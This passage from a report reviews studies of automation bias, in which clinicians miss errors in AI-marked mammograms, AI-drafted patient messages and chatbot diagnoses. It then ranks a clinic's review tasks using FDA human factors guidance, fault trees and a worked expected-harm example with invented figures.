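Experience clearly helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias but gives reasons not to apply the figures to clinical practice. The AI was fictitious, it erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the ratings. Every image also came with a suggestion, so the study didn't measure how the same radiologists performed alone. Each drop in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions therefore includes the loss of good advice as well as the harm from bad advice.

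### When the AI misses a cancer

When the software fails to mark a cancer, the radiologist has no wrong rating to disagree with. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of error. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases again with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious regions. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI had got wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy cases it had marked.

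The readers' median sensitivity on those 14 cancers was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. They were experienced and doing their usual work, yet they overlooked cancers they had been able to find six weeks earlier.

Readers correctly cleared 39% of the 14 healthy cases when the AI had falsely marked them, compared with 21% on their own. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area unaided, but only two did after the AI put three marks on it. Taib and colleagues conclude that makers should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss a false mark. But marking more areas slows readers down, as median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

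Readers may simply have become more reluctant to raise an alarm by the second round, which would also explain why they called fewer cases suspicious among both the cancers and the healthy cases. The study cannot rule this out because everyone read without the AI first. A second group that read the cases twice without AI would show whether this happened. Sánchez treats the finding as a signal rather than an established effect, which seems right for ten readers and a test set full of errors.

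Even so, it is the closest parallel to the ibuprofen case, in which the doctor missed something the AI had not mentioned. If the effect is real, seeing the draft makes it harder to notice what the draft omits (task 4).

### Doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages

In 2025 Biro and colleagues tested almost exactly the clinic's situation, in a simulation that Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. Twenty practising primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients and could edit each one before sending it. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

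- a typing error in the name of a medicine;
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 65% of the 20 doctors missed each error. Only five caught the ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts.

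Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited each faulty draft and left the error in, like the invented doctor who added a line about the garden.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the doctors said the drafts were helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Their satisfaction is poor evidence that they were catching the AI's errors.

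This simulation does not show that the AI caused the misses. All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so nobody knows how many would have overlooked the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves. Some might well have, but the doctors encountered the typing error in the medicine's name only because the draft contained it. A clinic needs a comparison group of doctors who write from scratch if it is deciding whether to buy a drafting tool, but not if it already has the tool and wants to know which errors its doctors miss.

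Twenty doctors is a small sample, and they knew that no real patient would receive the replies. This may have made them careless, or being in a study may have made them more careful than usual. But at least 65% of them missed each error, so the true rate would have to be much lower for the clinic not to worry about missed errors.

### Wrong diagnostic advice from a chatbot

Participants in Biro's simulation had to work from a draft, but a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 left doctors free to ignore the AI. In the trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All of them had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could see the chatbot's real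 recommendations. The other half could see a version in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

About 70% chose to consult the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three doctors who did not know which group each person was in scored everyone's reasoning. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with sound advice and 76.1% in the group with flawed advice.

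These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the whole loss came from the other three cases, it averaged about 28 points across them. But again, nobody worked without AI, so the gap between the groups combines the harm of bad advice with the lost benefit of good advice.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals with a baseline. Wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below that baseline, so bad advice can be worse than none. The review reports that correct recommendations raised the probability of a correct decision tenfold, but this presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.

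The Pakistani trial is also relevant to the AI Act, which requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. The doctors had 20 hours of training on such matters, and the errors still misled them. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. But it was not enough, and a clinic should not accept a training certificate as evidence that its doctors will catch errors.

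Doctors may be no more likely to follow wrong advice from a machine than from a colleague. Sánchez describes an experiment that gave doctors the same wrong advice, presented as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered to a similar extent. This seems to conflict with *Automation*, which calls the bias unique to automated settings, but the flight experiment compared an aid with no aid, not with a human adviser. The two findings are compatible if any adviser, human or automated, can have this effect. In that case the clinic should also worry about task 5, in which a doctor passes a doubtful draft to a colleague and then accepts whatever the colleague thinks.

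### Crowd workers and people doing their own jobs

Some researchers have looked for automation bias and not found it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examined 37 studies of people who used AI to analyse information or make decisions, including tasks outside medicine such as judging whether a criminal will reoffend or whom a college should admit. It counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The count of nine is approximate, because the list includes one study twice and is then divided into groups of five, two and three, which add up to ten.

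Of the ten studies that found automation bias, five used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and gave them tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Two more recruited people with relevant training but set them an unfamiliar task, such as labelling medical articles by topic. The last three had experts do a task from their own work, and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on realistic tasks.

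Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias comes from participants who have no incentive to review the AI properly. That is plausible for participants who earn more by finishing sooner, but it does not explain why the doctors in Biro's study and the screening readers in Taib's missed most of the errors while doing familiar work. Counting studies for and against the bias also gives small studies as much weight as large ones, even though a small study can easily fail to detect a bias that exists.

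The survey is still useful as a warning that if the clinic tested online workers in place of its doctors, that substitution alone would probably make the miss rates too high. The same argument suggests that experiments on crowd workers exaggerate the danger for an engineer who approves an AI's code changes. But people who inspect code by themselves miss many errors even without an AI to mislead them.

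### Attention, effort and reasonable trust

Researchers disagree about why competent people miss these errors, and the reason affects what the clinic should test and fix. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, "Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation", explains the bias by arguing that people with several things to do shift their attention away from whatever the machine appears to be handling. Laux and Ruschemeier report that researchers often understand the bias this way.

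Taib's eye-tracking data give this explanation some support. Readers made 0.44 fixations a second on the cancers the AI had missed, compared with 0.47 when they read without the AI. (AuntMinnie also reports slightly shorter fixations on these cases, but the earlier abstract gives the same figures for the healthy cases the AI had marked.) A 6% drop in fixation rate hardly seems enough to explain a fall in sensitivity from 71% to 39%. Perhaps the readers looked at the cancers but thought less about what they saw. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case and no competing task, so divided attention cannot be the only cause.

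Another possibility is that people are saving effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify, and Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people depended on it more as the number of variables grew. Saving effort would also explain why Taib's readers handled false marks much better than missing ones. A reader can quickly reject a false mark by checking the marked spot, but must search the whole image to find a cancer that the AI has not marked.

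Effort is a particular concern with drafted messages, because checking a draft thoroughly may take longer than writing the reply. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. The researchers compared AI-drafted replies with real ones and concluded that doctors may spend more time editing than they would have spent writing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots, AI drafts were generally longer than doctors' own replies and saved time only inconsistently, though many clinicians felt less burdened. If careful review saves no time, doctors who are expected to save time have a reason to review less carefully.

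Yet some of the missed errors were easy to catch. Doctors could see the misspelt medicine in one of Biro's drafts without opening another window, but at least 65% of them missed it. Dratsch's radiologists already had the mammogram in front of them and had to give a rating whatever the AI suggested. Agreeing with the AI would have saved them little work, so its suggestion must have changed what they saw or what they were willing to conclude.

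The third explanation is less critical of the reviewer, because a system that is usually right deserves some trust. People with the flight aid performed better on average than people without it. Biro and colleagues similarly suggest that their doctors' vigilance may have dropped because most drafts were sound. Suppose that one in 200 of the clinic's drafts is dangerous and that checking the record takes a minute. The doctor would then spend more than three hours, on average, finding each dangerous draft. He might reasonably feel that his patients would benefit more if he spent that time on something else.

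But this argument justifies an ordinary user's trust better than a reviewer's. The clinic has asked the doctor to find the few drafts that are wrong, and missing a serious bleed is just as harmful when such errors are rare. Reasonable trust should also fade as errors accumulate. Dratsch's fictitious system was wrong in 30% of the later cases, yet its suggestions still misled very experienced radiologists. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have led them to trust it for too long.

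None of these explanations fits every result, and there are probably several causes. The clinic can learn something about its own case by changing one thing at a time. If doctors catch the ibuprofen error once the screen shows the patient's medicines beside the draft, the main problem was the effort of opening the record. If they still miss it, knowing what they believed the AI had already checked should help the clinic tell whether they trusted it too much or had too little attention to spare.

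### Rejecting good advice

Doctors can also trust AI too little. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. Those with the model had a median score of 76%, and the others 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors using GPT-4 may have scored lower than the model alone because they wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test this. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks.

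GPT-4's successors give better advice, so the cost of ignoring them has probably risen.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust and override algorithms. According to an article in Medical Economics, about 75% of studies have found it, even when researchers told participants that the algorithm was more accurate than they were. It is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. The article also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone.

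One possible reason doctors are prone to both failures is the order in which they encounter their own opinion and the AI's. In Goh's study, doctors had to put questions to the model, and many had probably thought of a diagnosis by then. In Biro's study, doctors saw a finished answer from the start. The Pakistani trial fits this explanation less well because its doctors could form a view before they consulted the chatbot, though nobody recorded how many did.

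Gaube and colleagues note that overseers can add their own errors to an AI's work. In the clinic, a doctor might delete a correct warning because it looks fussy, or shorten a reply and lose the instruction to call an ambulance. If every draft in a test were wrong, a doctor who rejected everything would get top marks. The clinic's test therefore also needs sound drafts, and some should contain correct but surprising advice.

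Other contrary evidence comes from studies of overall performance. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tested radiologists on mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, and found that they distinguished the two groups better with AI than without it. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane contrasts Taib's results with another July 2026 study, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of specialists. These findings need not conflict with Taib's, because the AI was wrong in 28 of Taib's 60 cases, so that experiment measures how people perform when the AI fails. An AI that is usually right can improve overall performance while making its own errors harder to catch, as it did in the flight simulator.

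The best evidence from real consultations is also partly reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared the clinical notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient with the notes of doctors who had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and they did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment, so the doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot wholesale. But the trial is weak evidence about rare errors, because accepting one dangerous assessment among hundreds of sound ones would hardly change the notes as a group.

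### Conditions that change the miss rate

Several factors that a clinic can control or take into account seem to affect how many AI errors reviewers miss. One of the most promising is whether the reviewer forms a view before seeing the AI's answer. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people relied on the AI more when they saw its recommendation first, and decided more accurately when they formed their own view first. Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, advises trainees to form their own view first and calls this "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring on someone else's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *Tool to Teammate*, built the idea into a diagnostic system for a trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI assess the case separately, and the AI then writes a synthesis of the two assessments.

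A drafting tool does the opposite, since it is meant to spare the doctor from composing an answer. The clinic could still hold the draft back until the doctor has read the message and opened the record. This would take back some of the time the tool was supposed to save, and the clinic would have to test whether the delay was worthwhile.

Experience gives some protection against automation bias, as Dratsch's results show. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports similar findings from a study in which researchers manipulated the AI's output. The least experienced radiologists showed automation bias in 41.7% of the manipulated cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. When the AI also explained its output with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it, the figure for the least experienced fell to 20.0%. Sánchez warns, however, that a persuasive explanation can increase trust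 without helping anyone to recognise a wrong output.

Telling people that they are accountable has had disappointing results. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated scenarios and told some of them that they would have to answer for their performance. This made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been told they were, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may simply be more likely both to check and to feel accountable, so this finding doesn't show that the clinic would reduce errors by encouraging that feeling.

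Some of the same pilots later "remembered" cues that had not been there when they described their decisions. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) found a related weakness in second-year medical students, who could not reliably tell whether the AI had helped or harmed their reasoning. This is another reason for the clinic to prefer its logs to a doctor's memory of checking the medicines.

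Sánchez's review also covers two problems that develop over months and affect tasks that a test of single drafts would miss. One is a possible loss of skill. In four Polish endoscopy centres, 19 doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies they did without AI before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods and had no control group, so something else may have caused the drop. If the loss of skill is real, doctors who have used AI drafts for a year may write worse replies when the system is down.

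The other problem is that reviewers who see outputs one at a time can fail to notice how poor a system is. Hundreds of American hospitals were using a sepsis warning system before anyone independent had evaluated it. It missed two thirds of cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had not recognised this because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. A doctor in the clinic who reviews drafts one by one may likewise not realise that the drafting should be switched off, and so may fail at task 12, which is having that done.

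The table rates the evidence for each condition. It also shows which clinic tasks deserve a closer look as a result, using their numbers from the earlier list.

| Condition | Likely effect on missed errors | Strength of evidence | Clinic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is usually right | More of its errors get through | Weak: Biro's explanation is plausible, but the simulation did not vary reliability | 3 (compare with the record), 12 (have the drafting switched off) |
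| The AI is silent about a problem | More | Weak to moderate: a large effect in Taib and colleagues, but only ten readers in a fixed order | 4 (notice omissions) |
| Checking is laborious | More | Moderate: several studies agree, though many used crowd workers | 2 (open the record), 3 |
| The queue is long | Probably more | Weak: researchers often suggest it, but these experiments did not vary it | 2, 9 (return after an interruption) |
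| The reviewer is experienced | Fewer, but still many | Moderate: Dratsch and colleagues and AuntMinnieEurope point the same way | 3, 4 |
| The reviewer sees the AI's answer first | More | Moderate: the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche cite agree, but none tested drafted messages | 1 (read the message), 7 (decide whether to use a draft) |
| Managers impose accountability | No clear change | Weak: one experiment with pilots | 2, 3 |
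| The reviewer feels accountable | Possibly fewer | Weak: a correlation in Mosier and colleagues | 2, 3 |
| The reviewer has had AI training | Unknown; many errors still get through | Weak: one trial, without an untrained group | 3, 5 (choose what to do) |
| The reviewer has used AI for months | Possibly worse work without it | Weak: one before-and-after study | 8 (write without the AI) |

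## Ranking the tasks by the harm a reviewer's error would do

The clinic can test only a few of its twelve tasks. It could rank them by how badly a missed error could hurt a patient, or by an estimate of the total harm each kind of error will do in a year. Under the second method, a common minor error can outrank a rare severe one. In the worked example below, wrong appointment details top the list when tasks are ranked by yearly harm and drop off it when they are ranked by severity.

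### Ranking by severity alone

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The FDA leaves out probability for use errors, reasoning that it is very difficult to determine and that many of these errors are discovered only when people try the device in a simulation. Manufacturers therefore sort tasks by how severe the harm from an error could be, and the critical tasks are those where it could be serious.

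FDA's draft guidance *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2022) defines serious harm to include death and any injury that threatens life, causes permanent impairment or needs treatment to prevent such impairment. According to the consultancy Research Collective, the FDA revised its main human factors guidance in August 2026 and added definitions of serious harm and serious injury. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) confirms that the guidance still focuses on critical tasks.

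The FDA is right that probabilities are hard to get. Suppose the clinic's AI fails to recognise an emergency in one draft in 2,000. A team that read 2,000 drafts would find one such failure on average, but would have a 37% chance of finding none. The team would also need to estimate how often doctors miss these failures, and it would have almost no cases to base the estimate on.

Nobody at the clinic knows how often the AI recommends ibuprofen to patients on blood thinners either. Under the severity rule, catching that advice is still critical because serious bleeding can kill. A team that required a rate would have to leave the error out or make up a number.

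The rule also makes it harder to understate a danger. A manager who wants a shorter test would find it much harder to argue that a missed heart attack isn't serious than to claim that it's very unlikely, because nobody will have the data to disprove such a claim about a rare error.

The rule's main weakness is that it excludes few tasks. A mistake in almost any of the clinic's twelve tasks could contribute to a death. Even failing to report a bad draft (task 11) could, because the next patient may get the same advice. Whether a task is critical depends on the AI's error. Comparing the draft with the record (task 3) is critical if the draft contains a tenfold overdose, but not if it gives the wrong time for a routine blood pressure check. The clinic should therefore rank pairs of a task and an AI error that the task should catch.

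Even then, severity only divides the pairs into critical and not critical, so a clinic with fifteen critical pairs and time to test five would still not know which five to choose.

The rule also depends partly on probability, because it defines a critical task as one that "would or could" cause serious harm. A wrong appointment time could kill a patient if the appointment was for an urgent cancer scan. Somebody has to decide whether this is realistic enough to count, which means making a rough judgement of its probability.

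### Working up from the task and down from the harm

To rank by severity, the team needs to know which harms each task could lead to. In failure mode and effects analysis, it works upwards from each task, following every possible error to its worst realistic result and rating that result. Fiala and Maiorana (2026), in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, show the table that the FDA now recommends for recording this. A shortened version for the clinic might look like this, on a five-level scale where 5 is death:

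| Task | Possible use error | Hazardous situation | Potential harm | Severity | Critical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the message | Accepts the draft's view that chest pain is indigestion | A patient having a heart attack stays at home | Death | 5 | Yes |
| 3. Compare the draft with the record | Misses a tenfold dose | The patient takes an overdose | Poisoning that needs hospital treatment | 4 | Yes |
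| 3. Compare the draft with the record | Misses a wrong appointment time | The patient comes on the wrong day | A delay and a wasted journey | 1 | No |
| 4. Notice what the draft omits | Misses the absent warning about ibuprofen | A patient on apixaban takes ibuprofen | Serious bleeding | 4 | Yes |

The FDA's full table also has columns for the measures that control each risk and for how the maker will check that they work.

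Fault tree analysis works downwards from the harm. Some causes are dangerous only in combination, and engineers join these with an "and". Others are each sufficient, and engineers join them with an "or". Here is a small tree for the heart attack:

- **A patient having a heart attack stays at home on the clinic's advice.** All three of these must happen:
  - The AI drafts a reply that treats the pain as indigestion.
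  - The doctor lets the advice go out. Any one of these is enough:
    - He reads only the draft and not her message (task 1).
    - He reads the message and agrees that it is indigestion (task 1).
    - He is worried, but edits the wording when he should phone her (task 5).
    - He means to rewrite the reply and clicks "send" (task 6).
  - Nobody corrects the advice in time (task 10).

A team that worked only upwards would list these failures in separate rows and might not notice that they all lead to the same death. If the clinic tested only whether doctors recognise the symptoms, it would learn nothing about tasks 5, 6 and 10.

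Trees can also show that a task matters even when an error in it looks trivial. Leaving a record closed (task 2), for example, would appear in the trees for the ibuprofen reply, the overdose and any allergic reaction. Each task should be given the same severity as the worst harm above it in any tree, so opening the record would be one of the clinic's critical tasks.

The FDA's table has a column for severity but none for probability. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions*, the response to the 2022 draft from ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering society, objects that probability is a key part of failure mode analysis and that a table without it analyses hazards, not risks. The society has a point about the terminology, since the FDA's draft defined use-related risk as a combination of probability and severity. But adding a probability column would not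 have given manufacturers the figures to fill it.

### The FDA's new decision point

Manufacturers objected more strongly to the cost of the severity rule. The FDA's 2016 draft listed the device types whose makers should submit human factors data. The 2022 draft replaced that list with a general rule that the maker of any new device with even one critical task should submit a full report, including a test with users.

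Shapiro (2023), in *The New FDA Draft Human Factors Guidance*, applied the rule to a surgical mask, which has one critical task, fitting it correctly. Under the draft, a company would have to submit a test even if its mask were identical to one that the FDA had already cleared without such a test. Shapiro also complained that the FDA had not estimated how many more companies would need to test or shown what harm the existing practice had caused.

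The Medical Device Manufacturers Association also used the mask example. RAPS's *Human factors guidance* quotes its complaint that the FDA was "ignoring other relevant factors that should inform a risk-based determination." AdvaMed, a larger trade group, was milder. It accepted the need for clear expectations and asked for specific edits and a year to adapt, MedTech Dive reported. The FDA had defined "critical task" in 2016 in the same words it used in 2022, but several critics attacked it for introducing the idea, according to *FDA's human factors draft draws fire for introduction of 'critical task' concept* (McCarty, 2023). The change in 2022 was that a single critical task would determine what a company had to submit.

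These critics represented the companies that would have paid for the tests, but the mask is a fair example. Testing every task that could cause serious harm takes money and attention that might prevent more harm elsewhere.

The FDA issued the final guidance on 29 May 2026 and has applied it since 1 August. Companies now work through four decision points:

- **A:** Is this a change to a device that the FDA has already authorised? If it is new, the company goes straight to C.
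- **B:** Has anything changed in the user interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling? If not, a short summary is enough (Category 1).
- **C:** Does the device have critical tasks or, if it is a modified device, does the change add or affect any? If not, the company explains why (Category 2).
- **D:** Considering the interface's history of use, its complexity and how well existing safety measures work, should the company submit new test data? If so, it submits a full report with the test (Category 3). If not, it explains why (Category 2).

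The FDA addresses the mask problem with Decision Point D. Fiala and Maiorana give the example of a new blood lancet, a small blade for pricking a finger. It has critical tasks, but it is simple and resembles lancets that have been sold for years, so its maker need not submit a new test. They contrast it with an implanted infusion pump whose maker wants to replace the doctor's monochrome programming screen with a touchscreen tablet. That change affects critical tasks on a complex device with a history of use errors, so the FDA expects a full test.

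Companies have a lot of room to argue at this point. At the town hall recorded in FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), Maiorana said the weight of each of the three considerations varies by device, and declined to define a complex interface because complexity depends on who uses a device and where. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, asks whether a long record of safe use could excuse a complex interface from a new test, which the guidance leaves open. humanfactors.ca's *Decision Point D and Other Changes* lists circumstances that the FDA counts in favour of testing, including novel technology, recent complaints or recalls due to use error, and an increase in the harm an error could do.

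A company that wins the argument is still not exempt from testing. Decision Point D governs what it sends to the FDA, and Fiala confirmed at the town hall that the standard of testing is the same in every category. *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that if a modification affects critical tasks and the company argues that its existing safety measures still work, it should provide "objective evidence" of this. Lenz advises companies to have their test results ready because reviewers often ask for them.

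One of the FDA's examples is a poor fit for AI review. A company improves the algorithm in software that detects growths in the gut but leaves the screen unchanged. The FDA puts this change in Category 1, so a short statement is enough. That makes sense if the concern is that a doctor will misread the screen. But a new algorithm misses different growths, so the doctor has to catch different errors, which may be a reason to test reviewers again.

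The clinic isn't applying to the FDA, but it could consider the questions in the same order. Severity determines which tasks are critical, and likelihood is considered only afterwards, partly through the history of use errors. Anyone who wants to skip a test then has to justify it. Skipping one would be hard to justify for the clinic's drafting system, because the system has a short history, doctors in Biro's simulation missed most of the errors in similar drafts, and the main safety measure is the doctor whose performance is in doubt.

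### Scenarios, plants and reactors

IEC 62366-1, the international standard on the usability of medical devices, organises the choice around scenarios. As ISPE describes it, makers first identify the "hazard-related use scenarios", those that could lead to harm, and then select from them for the summative test. A scenario is a specific sequence of tasks by a specific user in a specific setting, together with the device's response. The task "compare the draft with the record" would therefore need more detail, such as "a locum doctor with thirty messages waiting compares a draft with a record that opens in another window". Using scenarios makes the list longer, but it stops a clinic from crossing off a task after testing it only in easy conditions.

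In British refineries and chemical plants, safety staff screen tasks for their potential to cause a major accident before they analyse any in detail. They typically ask how hazardous the equipment is, and whether the task changes its set-up or disables a protective device. It would be useful for the clinic's analysis to ask about disabling protections too, because someone who turns off the drug-interaction alert out of annoyance may do so only once, but removes a safeguard from every later reply.

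Nuclear regulators make the most use of probability. The NRC, the American regulator, publishes NUREG-1764, a guide to reviewing changes in what operators must do for safety. Reviewers first screen the affected actions for their importance to risk, then examine high-risk actions in detail, medium-risk actions less closely, and low-risk actions minimally or not at all. In NUREG-0711, the NRC also asks plant designers to identify important human actions using both probabilistic and deterministic analysis. In deterministic analysis, designers assume that an accident has started, however unlikely it is, and work out what operators must then do.

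The probabilistic part relies on models that estimate how often a reactor's core would be damaged. *Review of Findings for Human Error Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* summarises results for pressurised water reactors. After a leak, operators may have to switch the emergency pumps from a storage tank to the water collected in a sump. This action accounted for 1% to 16% of the estimated frequency of core damage, depending on the plant, averaging 6%. Feed and bleed, an emergency method of cooling the core, accounted for 1% to 10%, averaging 4%. In some cases a single human action was involved in as much as 40% of the estimated frequency.

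The same action can therefore matter sixteen times as much in one plant as in another, even though reactors are fairly alike. So a clinic should be wary of copying its ranking from a hospital with different patients and a different AI.

### Expected harm in the clinic

The clinic can make a much simpler estimate of the same kind. Each "and" in the heart attack tree becomes a multiplication:

**Expected harm = outputs × AI error rate × miss rate × chance nobody catches it later × severity**

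Each probability applies only to errors that got past the previous stage. For example, the miss rate is the share of drafts containing this error that doctors send without correcting it.

Suppose the clinic sends 100,000 AI-drafted replies a year and is considering three errors: a wrong appointment detail, a wrong dose, and a missed emergency, in which the draft gives routine advice to someone who needs urgent care. The team sets the severity of a wrong appointment detail at 1 and rates the other two relative to it.

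| Error | AI error rate | Miss rate | Chance nobody catches it later | Errors that take effect in a year | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed emergency | 1 in 2,000 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong dose | 1 in 500 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 12 | 40 | 480 |
| Wrong appointment detail | 1 in 20 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2,250 | 1 | 2,250 |

The AI's drafts miss 50 emergencies a year. The doctors let 20 of these drafts through, and in ten of those cases nobody intervenes in time. Pharmacists and patients catch most wrong doses, so only 12 of the original 200 take effect. Hardly anyone catches a wrong appointment detail until the patient turns up on the wrong day.

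Under the severity rule, the clinic would test the missed emergency and the wrong dose and drop the appointment error. But the appointment error has more expected harm than the other two combined, so ranking by expected harm puts it first. All the inputs are invented, but the miss rates are lower than those in Biro's simulation.

The ranking depends heavily on the severity scores. If the team scores a wrong appointment detail at 0.1, its expected harm falls from 2,250 to 225 and it drops from first place to last. Because 2,250 wrong appointment details take effect for every ten missed emergencies, missed emergencies rank higher only if one is worse than 225 wrong appointment details. It is 100 times as bad under the original scores and 1,000 times as bad under the revised ones.

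The higher figure seems easier to defend. If one missed emergency in ten is fatal, a severity of 100 treats a death as no worse than about 1,000 wrong appointments, even if the other nine patients come to no harm. Many people would consider 1,000 far too low. But no measurement will settle the exact severity, and a team that already knows which error it wants to test can easily choose a score that justifies testing it.

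Errors in the other inputs can change the ranking too. If the AI missed one emergency in 500 instead of one in 2,000, the expected harm from missed emergencies would be 4,000, and they would rank first under the original scores. The clinic might well be unable to tell these two rates apart after reading a few hundred drafts.

### How much depends on the reviewer

Nuclear engineers also calculate a safeguard's risk achievement worth, which is the total risk if the safeguard always failed divided by the present risk. The clinic's present total harm is 3,730. If doctors missed every emergency that the AI missed, the harm from those errors would rise from 1,000 to 2,500 and the total to 5,230. The risk achievement worth of the doctors' check is therefore 5,230 / 3,730, or 1.40.

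| Error | Severity rule | Expected harm | Expected harm if a wrong appointment scores 0.1 | Ratio if doctors always missed it (original scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed emergency | Test | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.40 |
| Wrong dose | Test | 480 | 480 | 1.30 |
| Wrong appointment detail | Drop | 2,250 | 225 | 1.60 |

The ratio happens to give the same order as expected harm on the original scores, but expected harm measures the damage that errors do now, while the ratio measures how much more damage they would do if the doctors stopped catching them. Suppose the doctors became very good at catching emergencies and missed only 5% of them. The expected harm from missed emergencies would fall to 125, the lowest of the three, and a clinic that ranked by expected harm would stop testing them. Yet the ratio would rise to 1.83, the highest of the three, because so much would now depend on the doctors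 staying that good. This is the best reason to calculate the ratio, since a check that works well is still worth testing from time to time, especially if a longer queue or a new screen might weaken it.

However, the ratio is not very informative with the clinic's present figures. American nuclear plants commonly treat equipment with a ratio above 2 as significant, and none of the clinic's errors has a ratio that high, partly because the doctors already miss 30% to 50% of these errors. Missing all of them could only double or roughly triple the harm from each. A low ratio can therefore mean that a check is unimportant or that people already do it badly. The ratio also depends on every guess in the expected harm formula, including the severity scores.

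### Small harms to many people, and harms to rights

The best argument for ranking tasks by expected harm is that small harms add up. In the example, about 43 patients a week get a wrong appointment detail. Some lose a day's wages or pay for a taxi, and other patients could have used the missed slots. If the clinic counted only serious injuries, it would ignore these harms even if the number rose to 43 an hour.

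Small errors can also accumulate in one person. In a separate draft guidance on analysing use-related risks, the FDA advises companies to consider repeated errors as well as single ones, because several together can do harm that one would not, according to a summary by The FDA Group, a consultancy. If the AI slightly understates a patient's dose every time she asks for a repeat prescription, no single reply would look serious, so the clinic should consider what a year of such replies would do to her.

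Outside medicine, a severity rule based on physical injury could miss most of the harm that matters. A wrong debt notice from a system like Robodebt may be for a modest sum that the recipient manages to pay, but thousands of such notices are still a serious failure by a government.

Some people will object that harms don't add up in the way the formula assumes, because no number of wasted journeys could be as bad as a death the clinic could have prevented. They could put deaths in a separate class and use the formula only within each class. This position is defensible, and it would bring the clinic back to something like the FDA's rule. But it doesn't imply that the clinic should ignore wrong appointments, particularly if fixing them is cheap.

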